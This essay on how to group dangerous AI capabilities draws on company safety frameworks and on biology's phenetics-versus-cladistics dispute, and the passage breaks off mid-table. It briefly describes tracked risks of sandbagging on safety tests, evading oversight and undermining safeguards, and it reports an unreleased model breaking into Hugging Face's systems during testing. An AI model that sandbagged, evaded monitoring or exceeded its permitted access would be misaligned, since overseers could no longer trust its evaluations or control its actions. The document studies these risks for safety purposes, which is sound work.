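# Should dangerous AI capabilities be grouped by similarity or by origin?

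## What lists of dangerous capabilities group, and why the grouping matters

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. The companies that build the most advanced models keep lists of these capabilities, and some governments do too. A company uses its list to decide what to test a new model for, what safeguards to add and whether to release the model. Each list divides the capabilities into groups, with weapons biology under one heading and hacking under another. Developers reason from these groups, and sometimes use the result of one test to draw conclusions about capabilities in the same group that nobody tested. The grouping affects those conclusions, and there is more than one defensible way to draw the groups.

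### Capabilities and how developers test for them

A capability is what a system can do when someone prompts it well and gives it suitable tools, which may differ from what it tends to do. A chatbot may refuse every question about nerve agents while the relevant chemistry is still in the model. Anyone who gets past the refusal, or steals the model and trains the refusal away, can get that chemistry. Lists of dangerous capabilities sometimes combine ability and tendency. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps its list in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has an entry for "sandbagging", meaning both an ability and a propensity to perform differently on safety tests than in real use.

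A capability evaluation tests what a system can do at its best. OpenAI runs its evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Some evaluations run automatically, against a pass mark that OpenAI fixes in advance. Others are slow and expensive, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out harmful help. OpenAI describes the automatic tests as proxies for the capability, and it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to use it.

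Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes an unusually concrete procedure for testing a model's hacking ability. Testers begin with simple puzzles, in which the model must exploit a single weakly defended target, and they count a puzzle as solved if any of ten independent attempts succeeds. A model that scores below 75% in every category of puzzle is rated "moderate or lower" risk, and testing can stop there. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated "high" risk, and Meta holds back the deployment until harder tests are complete. In one of these tests, the model attacks a corporate-scale network with standard defences, and a single complete success that sets off no alarms confirms the "high" rating.

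Results like these affect how companies develop and release models. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category it tracks. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold needs them during development as well. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed down because of this finding and a separate security incident. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026)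 concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful hacking, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Google was more cautious with its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon. At the end of that month it withheld the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

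### The categories in force in late 2026

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, covers models from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Its main unit is the critical capability level, which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path if nobody added safeguards. Version 3.1 added lower levels, called tracked capability levels, for significant but not severe harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts five critical levels and two tracked ones.

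Three of the critical levels concern misuse by people: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and manipulation that changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The other two concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D). A model reaches the lower one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost. Of the two tracked levels, one covers CBRN help on a smaller scale. The other, "stealth and situational awareness", covers a model that understands its own deployment and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it will undermine human control. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition when Rijo wrote in late September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety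 & Security Report* (October 2026) keeps both critical and tracked levels, but puts the assessments of AI research and misalignment under the heading "loss of control".

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five Research Categories cover capabilities that do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" the document, which Constantin (2026) described as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No version 3 appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and acknowledges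 that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

In the second version of its framework, Meta names three domains: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Within these domains it lists eight catastrophic outcomes and, for each one, the capabilities that would help bring it about.

The three companies worry about much the same abilities and file them differently:

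| Ability | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | CBRN | Biological and Chemical | Chemical & Biological |
| Help with nuclear or radiological weapons | CBRN | Nuclear and Radiological (research only) | No domain of its own |
| Hacking | Cyber | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Manipulation and scams | Harmful Manipulation | Persuasion dropped in 2025 | Large-scale scams, under Cybersecurity |
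| Automating AI research | ML R&D and Misalignment | AI Self-improvement | Loss of Control |
| Evading oversight | ML R&D and Misalignment | Sandbagging; Undermining Safeguards (research only) | Loss of Control |

### Sorting by harm

All three companies start from a kind of harm and work back to the abilities that could produce it. Four of OpenAI's five criteria for a Tracked Category concern the harm. There must be a plausible causal path to it, and it must be severe, not already possible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The fifth criterion is that evaluators can measure the capability.

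Categories drawn this way need not put similar skills together. Meta puts large-scale fraud under cybersecurity, with examples that include grooming victims and running tens of thousands of fake accounts. Grooming a victim seems closer to manipulation than to finding a flaw in source code. The skill most similar to finding flaws in code is probably ordinary programming, which is on none of the lists because it is not dangerous in itself. Meta takes this similarity into account by typically testing a model for cyber risk once it reaches a certain standard of coding. Google also notes that its assessments must look at agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding, which apply to all its categories.

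The categories do not group capabilities by origin either. In their published criteria for what belongs on their lists, OpenAI and Meta do not mention the training data that produced a skill or the parts of the network that carry it out. Google does not mention them in its definition of a critical capability level either.

Still, these lists sometimes rely on assumptions about similarity. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for its whole biological and chemical category, which works only if chemical ability does not get ahead of biological ability. In 2025, the company also split up its Model Autonomy category. It made self-improvement a separate category partly because that capability poses a distinct risk and partly because it is measured with different tests.

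### Models as rows, tests as columns

Nearly all the evidence on how capabilities hang together comes from one kind of table. Each row is a model, each column is a test, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the score of model *i* on test *j*. Here is a small one with invented scores:

| | Biology | Chemistry | Software flaws | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 58 | 30 | 50 |
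| Model A, trained further on code | 55 | 54 | 72 | 50 |
| Model B | 52 | 55 | 74 | 48 |
| Model C | 85 | 82 | 33 | 51 |

Grouping the rows means classifying models. The retrained version of A is similar to B, since no score differs by more than three points between the two, but grouping by origin puts it with A because its developer made it from A.

Grouping the columns classifies capabilities. Across these four models, biology and chemistry rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.99, while biology and software flaws tend to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.70. Biology and chemistry therefore form a group by similarity, although with only four models, either correlation could easily be due to chance. The table doesn't show whether the two skills also share an origin. They might come from the same textbooks in the training data and rely on the same internal mechanisms,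 or Model C's developer might have bought good data on both subjects.

The question is how to group dangerous capabilities, but much of the available evidence is about how models are related. Proof that one model descends from another does not show that biology and chemistry capabilities belong together. A researcher who knows the ancestry can compare parent and child to see which scores moved together, but this extra step is easy to skip. Tests also don't match capabilities one to one, because several tests may probe one capability and one test may draw on several.

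### Where a model comes from

Grouping capabilities by origin requires some understanding of how developers make models. In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random, and each error changes them slightly. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage, though usually no one has chosen the particular skills that result.

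Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, teach a model to refuse some requests, or strengthen one skill, such as programming. The new model starts from the old model's weights, so the old model is its parent in a fairly literal sense.

Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models into a new model, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. It generally works best when the parents have the same architecture and a common ancestor.

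In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student acquires behaviour from the teacher, but it may have a different size and design and need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so it is debatable whether it counts as a descendant.

A model's lineage is the record of which models it came from, by any of these routes. Developers already use lineage to classify models. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities stem mainly from the same foundational training run. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model it distils or fine-tunes from one that fell short of the High threshold. Meta gives a lightly modified model the same risk rating as the original. None of them relies on lineage alone. Google still tests new versions, and OpenAI makes an exception where it has reason to suspect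 a significant jump in ability. Meta also groups models by similarity, comparing each new one with a "reference class" of models that have similar expected abilities and computing needs.

So the companies sort models largely by origin and capabilities by harm, though none of them describes its practice in those words. Sorting capabilities by origin is not straightforward, because a skill has no identifiable parent the way a fine-tuned model does. The origin of a capability has to mean either the training that produced it or the mechanism (the internal components and computation) by which the model exercises it. These two definitions can produce different groupings, since two networks might learn the same skill from the same data but use different mechanisms to exercise it.

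### The question

The question is whether a list of dangerous capabilities should group two of them because models' results on them look alike or rise and fall together, or because they come from the same training history or the same internal mechanism. Biologists argued over the equivalent choice for living things from the 1960s to the 1980s. Nobody seems to have published the question in quite this form for AI. Some researchers openly defend one answer, but others only presuppose one in how they work, so the positions attributed to them here are reconstructions.

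How dangerous capabilities should be grouped depends on what the groups are for. One purpose is to let testers estimate a new model's scores on some tests in a group from its scores on the others. OpenAI assumes such estimates are possible when it uses biological tests as indicators for chemistry.

They also want the groups to last when new models and tests arrive. The current lists change quickly. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and five months later *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google was adding harmful manipulation to its own. Anthropic put three new versions of its equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect between late April and early July 2026.

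The hardest task is to warn of capabilities that nobody has seen yet. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

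## How biologists argued over similarity and descent

Systematics is the branch of biology that studies how living things are related and sorts them into named groups. For about a hundred years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, systematists drew family trees with very little explicit method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021) describes how specialists relied on their long experience of a group to judge which similarities were signs of kinship. They mostly agreed when the signs were clear, but they had no procedure for settling unclear cases, and critics complained that the more eminent biologist tended to win.

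Two groups of reformers tried to replace this judgement with rules. Pheneticists, also known as numerical taxonomists, wanted to group organisms by overall similarity, without considering evolution. Cladists wanted to group organisms only by common descent. The two groups argued with each other and with the traditionalists from the 1960s into the 1980s, in a dispute some historians call the Systematics Wars.

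### Grouping by overall similarity

In the 1950s Robert Sokal bet his colleagues over lunch that he could classify organisms better with mathematics than they could with traditional methods. Sokal worked in the entomology department at the University of Kansas. He knew a lot of statistics and had no particular interest in taxonomy. Sterner (2014) recounts what followed in *Well-Structured Biology*. Charles Michener, the department's leading bee specialist, gave Sokal data on 122 characters (features that can vary from one organism to another) of 98 bee species. Michener accepted the result as a slight improvement on his own classification, and they published it together. They realized only a couple of years later that the calculation had made no use of evolution.

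Peter Sneath came to much the same method from medicine. While studying infections by the bacterium *Chromobacterium* in London, he sorted 38 strains into two broad groups and wondered whether the groups were different species. The existing taxonomy of bacteria was little help, because bacteriologists gave some characters more importance than others for no clear reason and proposed family trees on little evidence. Sokal and Sneath began working together, and their *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963) became the manifesto of the new school.

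The method starts with specimens and a long list of characters. Any character may go on the list unless it is logically redundant, so a taxonomist can record the number of legs or the number of pairs of legs, but not both. The scores go into a matrix with a row for each organism and a column for each character. Every column gets the same weight. Traditional taxonomists gave extra weight to characters they thought important in evolution, and Sokal and Sneath wanted to keep such opinions out.

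The taxonomist then computes how similar each pair of organisms is. If every character has two states, the simplest measure is the number of characters on which they differ. A clustering algorithm joins the two most similar organisms and computes the distance from the new cluster to everything else, for instance by averaging over its members. It then joins the next closest pair and continues until a single cluster remains. The result is a dendrogram, a branching diagram in which the height of each join shows how different the joined clusters are.

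Sokal and Sneath insisted that these steps run in one direction. A taxonomist who dislikes the dendrogram may start again with different characters or a different algorithm, but may not adjust a weight partway through. Anyone with the same matrix and the same algorithm will therefore get the same classification. Sokal and Sneath trusted the result because they regarded the recorded characters as a sample from a much larger population of traits, ultimately contained in the genome, and expected the classification to stabilize as the sample grew.

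The rules still left open which of the many similarity measures and clustering methods to use, and different choices can produce different groups from the same matrix. Sneath acknowledged such difficulties but thought his opponents faced them too. In *The Troubled Growth of Statistical Phylogenetics*, Felsenstein (2001) recalls that the 1963 book set off an explosion of work by mathematicians interested in clustering but won few converts in systematics.

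### Grouping by descent

Willi Hennig, a German entomologist, published the founding text of cladistics in German in 1950, and a 1966 version in English made it widely known. Hennig judged how closely two species were related only by how recently they shared a common ancestor. A crocodile is more closely related to a bird than to a lizard if crocodiles and birds share an ancestor that lizards do not.

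Nobody can observe the ancestors, so cladists have to infer them from traits. Two species' traits are homologous if both species inherited them from a common ancestor. The mammary glands of humans and elephants are homologous, for example. But homology alone does not show that two species belong together. Mice, platypuses, turkeys and lizards all develop inside an amniotic sac. They inherited the sac from a very old common ancestor, so it gives no reason to group mice with platypuses and leave out lizards. Mammary glands do give a reason, because they appeared after the ancestors of mammals had separated from those of birds and lizards.

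Hennig therefore distinguished derived states of a character, which are new in the group under study, from ancestral states, which are older. The evidence for a group is a shared derived trait, or synapomorphy. Wiley (1975), in *Karl R. Popper, Systematics, and Classification*, defines it as a state that two groups inherited from their immediate common ancestor and that earlier ancestors lacked. Whether a trait is derived depends on the comparison. The amniotic sac is ancestral when a biologist compares mice with lizards, but it is a shared derived trait of mice and lizards when the biologist also includes frogs, which lack it.

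To build a classification, a cladist scores the characters and works out which state of each one is derived, usually by comparing the group with an outgroup, a relative outside it. A state that the outgroup also has is probably ancestral. The cladist then looks for the tree on which the derived states have to arise the fewest times, a criterion known as parsimony, and gives formal names only to monophyletic groups, or clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants.

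That last rule invalidated some familiar groups. If birds descend from dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs, and a class of reptiles that excludes birds is not a proper group. The traditionalist Ernst Mayr, who coined the name "cladists" in derision, still classified birds separately from reptiles because birds had changed so much.

### A lizard, a crocodile and a bird

An invented example with ten two-state characters shows how the methods can produce different groupings. In the table, 0 is the ancestral state, which a frog also has, and 1 is the derived state.

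| | Characters 1–3 | Characters 4–9 | Character 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Crocodile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The crocodile and the bird share three derived traits, the bird has six of its own, and the lizard has one.

A numerical taxonomist counts the characters on which each pair of animals differs. The crocodile and the lizard differ on four (1, 2, 3 and 10), the crocodile and the bird on six (4 to 9), and the lizard and the bird on all ten. The smallest distance is 4, so the algorithm joins the crocodile and the lizard first. It then joins the bird to them at a height of 8, the average of the bird's distances from the two, (6 + 10)/2.

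A cladist ignores most of these characters. Characters 4 to 9 changed only in the bird, so the crocodile and the lizard match on them only because both kept the ancestral state. Character 10 changed only in the lizard. The first three characters support a tree that joins the crocodile to the bird. That tree needs ten changes, one for each derived trait. A tree that joins the crocodile to the lizard needs thirteen, because each of the first three traits must either arise twice or arise once and then disappear in the lizard.

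Clustering gives a different answer from the cladist's because the lineages changed at different rates. On the cladist's tree, the branch leading to the common ancestor of the crocodile and the bird has three changes. After that ancestor, the bird's branch has six changes and the crocodile's has none, although both have lasted equally long. The lizard's branch has one. The distance between any two animals is the sum of the changes along the path connecting them. The crocodile is therefore closer to the lizard than to the bird whenever the bird's own branch is longer than the shared branch and the lizard's branch combined, and here 6 is greater than 3 + 1. If the bird had only three changes on its own branch, its distance from the crocodile would be 3 and clustering would give the cladist's answer.

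Real rates of evolution do vary this much. In *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis*, Farris (1983) thinks it likely that horseshoe crabs have evolved more slowly than insects, and that tooth counts change more often in fishes than in mammals.

A pheneticist can defend the clustering by replying that the crocodile in the table really is more like the lizard than like the bird, and that the dendrogram is wrong only if someone reads it as a family tree. The distances also contain information about descent that simple clustering misses. If the frog is added to the matrix as a fourth animal, with 0 for every character, its distances to the lizard, the crocodile and the bird are 1, 3 and 9. If branches may differ in length, a tree that separates the crocodile and the bird from the lizard and the frog can reproduce all six distances exactly, and no other branching pattern can. In 1967, Luigi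 Cavalli-Sforza and Anthony Edwards published a method of this sort, which chooses the tree whose branch lengths best fit the observed distances. Someone who wants the family tree can therefore measure similarity without joining the crocodile to the lizard, provided they don't assume that the most similar pair must be the most closely related.

### Likeness that evolved more than once

No trait in that example evolved twice, so the disagreement came from rates of evolution alone. A separate problem is homoplasy, which is similarity that evolved independently rather than being inherited from a common ancestor. Birds and bats both have wings, but flight evolved separately in each. A group of "flying tetrapods" (tetrapods are four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants) would have at least two origins.

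Whether a similarity counts as homoplasy can depend on how one describes it. The wings of birds and bats are both modified forelimbs, and as forelimbs they are homologous. In a less familiar example, Wiley notes that smelts and members of the guppy family both have modified anal fins, but the modifications are so different that he would reject the idea that these species inherited them from a common ancestor.

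Homoplasy can mislead both schools. Numerical taxonomists count it like any other similarity, and cladists can mistake it for a shared derived trait, which they treat as evidence of common ancestry. Hennig's rule was to presume that a likeness is homologous unless there is evidence against it. Since real characters often support different trees, this amounts to choosing the tree that requires the fewest homoplasies, which is the parsimony criterion again.

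Critics objected that parsimony works only if homoplasy is rare. Farris answered with an example of three species, A, B and C, in which ten derived traits appear to unite A and B and one appears to unite B and C. Parsimony groups A with B. That grouping is correct if even one of the ten traits was inherited from an ancestor that only A and B share, even if the other nine are homoplasies. If only one of the eleven traits is sound and nobody knows which, it is still ten times as likely to be one that groups A with B. If all eleven are homoplasies, they are not evidence for either grouping. Farris concluded that common homoplasy weakens the case for the most parsimonious tree but never, on its own, supports a different one.

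He compared this to fitting a straight line to scattered points. Statisticians usually choose the line that minimizes the scatter, but they don't conclude that the true scatter is small.

The geneticist Felsenstein had already described, in 1978, a model of evolution in which parsimony is certain to pick the wrong tree once a biologist has collected enough characters. It does so when two lineages that are not close relatives both change quickly, because they then arrive at the same state by chance more often than slow-changing relatives keep evidence of their brief shared history. Farris replied that the model was unrealistic, because characters do not all change according to the same probabilities and a careful anatomist would notice many of the false matches.

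Felsenstein's argument seems logically stronger. Farris's ten-to-one argument assumes that each of the eleven characters is equally likely to be the sound one. In Felsenstein's model, the homoplasies mostly support the same wrong pair, so ten matching traits could all reflect the same bias. Farris was right that the model does not show how often this happens in nature. But it shows that unequal rates of evolution, which mislead simple clustering even without homoplasy, can also mislead cladists when combined with enough homoplasy.

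### Which groups support better predictions

Sneath thought biology needed a general-purpose classification that would be useful to people with many different questions. Special classifications could supplement it. He held that the best general-purpose classification lets people make the largest number of statements about an organism from knowing only its group. In his view, groups based on similarity did this best, and groups based on descent were of little use for general purposes if they differed too much from groups based on similarity.

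The invented example supports him if we simply count the characters on which all members of a group match. The crocodile matches the lizard on six of the ten characters and the bird on four.

Farris argued for the opposite conclusion in a series of papers between 1979 and 1982, and restated it in 1983. He judged a classification by how efficiently it describes the characters of everything in it. A good classification lets a biologist state a feature once, in the definition of one group, instead of repeating it for several. Stating a feature once corresponds to supposing that it arose once, in the species from which the group descends. Farris therefore held that the most parsimonious tree also gives the most informative classification.

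His measure favours the cladist's grouping on the same ten characters. If the crocodile is grouped with the bird, a biologist lists the first three characters, all derived, once for the pair, then six more for the bird and one for the lizard, for a total of ten entries. If the crocodile is grouped with the lizard, the biologist has to list those three characters twice, once for the crocodile and once for the bird, which brings the total to thirteen.

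So the same table supports either school, depending on what one counts. Sneath's measure counts any agreement, including the shared absence of feathers. Farris's measure treats the ancestral state as a default that needs no entry. Without that default, a biologist would have to list the state of every character for the whole collection and then every departure from it, and both classifications of these three animals would need twenty entries.

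Faith (1983) found Farris's definition of information explicit and logical, but questioned whether it required grouping by descent. He used the definition to examine groups that leave out some of an ancestor's descendants, such as the traditional reptiles, which exclude birds, because traditionalists had claimed such groups were more predictive.

A more basic limitation of both counts above is that they summarize characters already scored, whereas a prediction is ordinarily about something nobody has looked at yet. Some biologists came closer to a test by comparing the classifications they got from separate sets of characters.

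Hennig doubted that "prediction" means anything for a classification. His doubt has some merit, because a list of groups gives no basis for prediction without a reason to expect the members of a group to agree on unexamined traits. Sneath's reason was roughly that organisms that agree on a large sample of traits should agree on most of the rest. A cladist can appeal to inheritance, since each newly examined trait passed down the same family tree as the others and its distribution should tend to follow the same branches.

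Whether ancestry or overall similarity is the better guide probably depends on the trait. Ancestry should be a good guide to traits that change slowly, or that arose early and stayed. A person who found an unfamiliar animal with mammary glands could reasonably expect it to have hair and three small bones in the middle ear, since all mammals inherited these. Overall similarity may be a better guide to traits that depend on how an animal lives now. For predicting those, the crocodile's many resemblances to the lizard could be more useful than its kinship with birds. Neither Sneath's count nor Farris's shows which sort of trait is more common.

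### The charge of circular reasoning

The pheneticists' most serious objection was that classification cannot start from descent, because biologists have to infer descent from the very similarities they are classifying. A cladist needs the family tree to decide which similarities are homologous (inherited from a common ancestor), but has to know which are homologous to draw the tree. Sokal and Sneath considered this a vicious circle. They proposed classifying by similarity first and speculating about evolution only once the classification was complete.

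Hennig agreed that the reasoning ran in both directions and called it "reciprocal illumination". A biologist makes a provisional tree from some characters, checks it against other characters and against where the species live, and then corrects the first judgements. He quoted an ethnographer's remark that the charge of circularity "applies logically, but not to practical investigation". This reply is a bit thin. It describes how scientists work, which the pheneticists already knew, but doesn't explain why the procedure should lead to the truth.

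Wiley gave a fuller reply, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are conjectures that scientists test by trying to refute them. Wiley argued that a homology is a hypothesis that has to survive two stages of testing, not an observed fact from which a biologist deduces the evolutionary tree.

The first stage concerns the trait itself and does not use a tree. Suppose two of three fish species have spines in the dorsal fin, and a biologist proposes that the two inherited them from a common ancestor. The biologist can examine the fine structure of the spines and how they develop in the embryo. If these differ greatly between the two species, the hypothesis becomes doubtful. Wiley requires each test to use a criterion other than the one that first suggested the homology. If two structures looked homologous because they occupy the same position in the body, their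 position cannot also be used to confirm the homology.

In the second stage, the biologist compares the hypothesis with other characters. The spines imply that two of the species are more closely related to each other than to the third. Other traits, examined separately, may support or contradict this grouping. The more independent characters agree on a tree, the better supported it is. A character that disagrees with a well-supported tree is either a homoplasy or a sign that the tree is wrong, so the biologist re-examines that character.

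This answers the charge of circular reasoning, as long as the characters are independent. A biologist who uses one character to support a tree, and then uses the tree to support a claim about a different character, has not assumed the conclusion. But ten characters that all result from a single adaptation would agree with one another whatever the tree was, and Farris accepted that a biologist should not count linked characters as separate evidence.

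But Wiley was willing to use the pheneticists' own criteria in his first stage, which relies on detailed similarity. He refused, however, to let the total amount of similarity decide the outcome.

Sneath still held that phenetic classifications, unlike family trees, can be verified. The true tree is unknown, he argued, and every reconstruction depends on assumptions about how evolution works that nobody can test directly. Farris's answer, which he gave to other critics, was that no science could meet a demand for proof. Sneath had a point about direct tests, but verifying a phenetic classification shows only that someone did the calculation correctly, not that its groups are the right ones.

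The spread of molecular data made the objection much less pressing. Biologists could now compare the sequences of proteins, and later of DNA, and check whether they gave the same trees as anatomy. Some parts of a DNA sequence change mostly by chance rather than by natural selection, so they are less likely than wings or fins to converge on the same form. In 1967 Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash published a tree based only on the protein cytochrome *c*. It put turtles closer to birds than to snakes, which Fitch and Margoliash listed among its anomalies. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the vast majority of molecular studies since then have placed turtles next to the group that contains birds and crocodiles.

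### How the dispute ended

The cladists won the argument over how to name groups. Ward, Brady and colleagues (2016) write in *Phylogenetic classifications are informative, stable, and pragmatic* that most systematists now want every named group above the species level to be monophyletic. Biology textbooks classify birds as reptiles and have dropped "Pisces", the old group of fishes, because it left out the four-limbed animals that descend from fish. Entomologists have moved termites into the cockroach order. People still use words such as "fish", "moth" and "algae" in ordinary speech, where they do no harm.

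Ward and colleagues are partisans, writing to oppose a proposal to bring back groups of the old kind, but their argument about stability is strong. If taxonomists may separate a group from its relatives for being very different, they have to decide how different is different enough. Their example is *Temnothorax*, a genus of hundreds of ant species. Some of these species live as parasites in other ants' nests, and taxonomists used to give them genera of their own because they looked so distinctive. But some free-living *Temnothorax* in the Caribbean look at least as unusual, with every degree of strangeness in between, so there is no obvious place to draw the line. Allowing only complete clades removes the need for that line. Names still change when biologists revise the tree, but the revisions should become fewer as the evidence improves.

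The cladists' method of finding the tree, parsimony, was less successful than their rule for naming groups. In most work, the statistical approach that Farris attacked has replaced parsimony. A biologist writes down a model of how DNA changes, with adjustable parameters such as the rates at which one chemical letter replaces another. The model can explicitly include unequal rates of change. For each candidate tree, a computer calculates the likelihood, P(data | tree, parameters), which is the probability of the observed sequences if that tree and those parameters were correct. The biologist prefers the tree that makes this probability highest. Felsenstein published the first practical algorithm for the calculation in 1981, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, likelihood methods are the most commonly used in the field.

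Phenetics lost as a theory of classification, but much of its methodology survived. Systematists still record characters in a matrix and analyse it with an algorithm, and Sterner traces the modern division between people who study methods and people who study particular organisms back to Sokal and Sneath. Sokal even helped write the first published parsimony algorithm, with Joseph Camin in 1965. Some cladists, known as pattern cladists, regard a tree as a summary of how characters are distributed rather than a record of history, and think that claims about evolution need a further argument.

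Classification also came to matter less. A biologist studying how flowers and their pollinators evolved together now consults an evolutionary tree and has little need for the official names of the groups on it. Felsenstein called this attitude the "It-Doesn't-Matter-Very-Much school" and said that systematists had "voted with their feet" for it long before he named it.

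## The case for grouping capabilities by observed similarity

Sokal and Sneath's approach, applied to dangerous capabilities, would group two capabilities when models' results on them are similar or rise and fall together, regardless of how training produced the capabilities. Many researchers who study test scores work as if they accepted this approach, but nobody seems to have explicitly defended it for dangerous capabilities, so the case for it is partly a reconstruction.

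### Why start from behaviour

The harm a model can cause depends on what it does. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's network, the damage is the same whether the model learned the skill from security manuals or while learning to program. This alone supports only testing behaviour, which hardly anyone disputes. The case for grouping by behaviour also depends on how developers use the groups. If every model that is good at finding software flaws is also good at exploiting them, a high score on a test of the first skill is a reason to take precautions against both, and a tester who is short of time can run one test instead of two.

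Outsiders are also mostly limited to studying behaviour in the strongest models, because the developers usually keep the weights and training data secret. In July 2026 two government bodies that test AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the company Moonshot AI, with that of leading closed models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the evaluators tested the closed models with their safeguards disabled, to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary users can't do that, so such testing presumably depends on the developers' cooperation, but evaluators can do it without knowing how the developers trained the models.

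Grouping capabilities by similarity does not require a theory of training. An evaluator who groups them by their scores does not have to decide whether a distilled model counts as a descendant of its teacher, or find out which data gave a model a particular skill. The same calculation works for a model trained by an entirely new method, and anyone with the same scores can repeat it.

### How factor analysis works

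With 44 tests there are 946 pairs, which is too many correlations to sort into groups by eye. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, and they deal with it using factor analysis, which models the way many scores vary together as the result of a few unobserved variables, called latent factors.

For each model, the method assumes that

scores = loadings × factor values + error.

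Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes this as x = Lf + e, where x lists a model's scores on p tests and f lists its values on a smaller number k of factors. L is a table with p rows and k columns, and each entry, called a loading, is how strongly one test depends on one factor. The error e is whatever the factors leave out, such as the effect of a confusing instruction on a single test. Analysts usually rescale each test first so that its scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

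Suppose a hacking test has a loading of 0.9 on a "software" factor and 0.1 on a "biology" factor. A model with a value of 1 on software and −0.5 on biology should score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. If it scores 1.0, the error is 0.15.

Analysts can't observe the loadings or the factor values, so they infer both from the correlations between tests. If the factors are uncorrelated with each other, and the errors are too, the correlation between two tests is the sum, over all the factors, of the products of their loadings. Two tests that load 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor, and not at all on any other, should have a correlation of 0.72. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations. Under the same assumptions, the square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for a loading of 0.9.

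The analyst still has to make some choices, such as how many factors to keep, since adding another always improves the fit. A common rule, due to the psychologist Henry Kaiser, is to keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than a single test. A stricter rule, parallel analysis, is to keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

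The analyst also chooses a rotation. When there are two or more factors, infinitely many tables of loadings fit the correlations equally well, much as a surveyor can describe the same field with axes pointing north and east or along its hedges. Most analysts choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret, in which each factor has high loadings on a few tests and low loadings on the rest. They then name each factor based on the tests with high loadings, for example "reasoning".

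Tests that load mainly on the same factor form a group. These groups can overlap, unlike the clusters in a dendrogram, because one test may load on several factors. Overlap seems right for a capability such as automated hacking, which probably requires both programming and planning.

Some of the studies below use principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis but has no error term. A quirk of a single test can therefore end up in a component that is supposed to represent a shared ability.

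### Eight factors from 44 tests

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 language models on 44 tests. The models came from 24 families. The open ones had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and the rest were proprietary models such as Gemini and Claude. In 25 tests the model picks from fixed answers, and in the other 19 it writes free text, such as a summary, which another language model grades. The team ran each test with three differently worded prompts and averaged the results.

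They settled on eight factors by combining Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors together account for 85% of the variation. To name each factor, they gave language models descriptions of the tests with unusually large loadings on it, asked them to name the skill, and edited the suggestions. The names did not affect the numerical results.

| Factor | Examples of tests that load strongly on it |
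|---|---|
| General language understanding | Detecting paraphrases; judging whether a review is positive |
| Fine-grained entailment and bias | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another |
| Reading long documents | Answering questions about a document; summarizing news |
| Truthful instruction-following | Answering without repeating popular misconceptions |
| Specialist knowledge | Medical exam questions |
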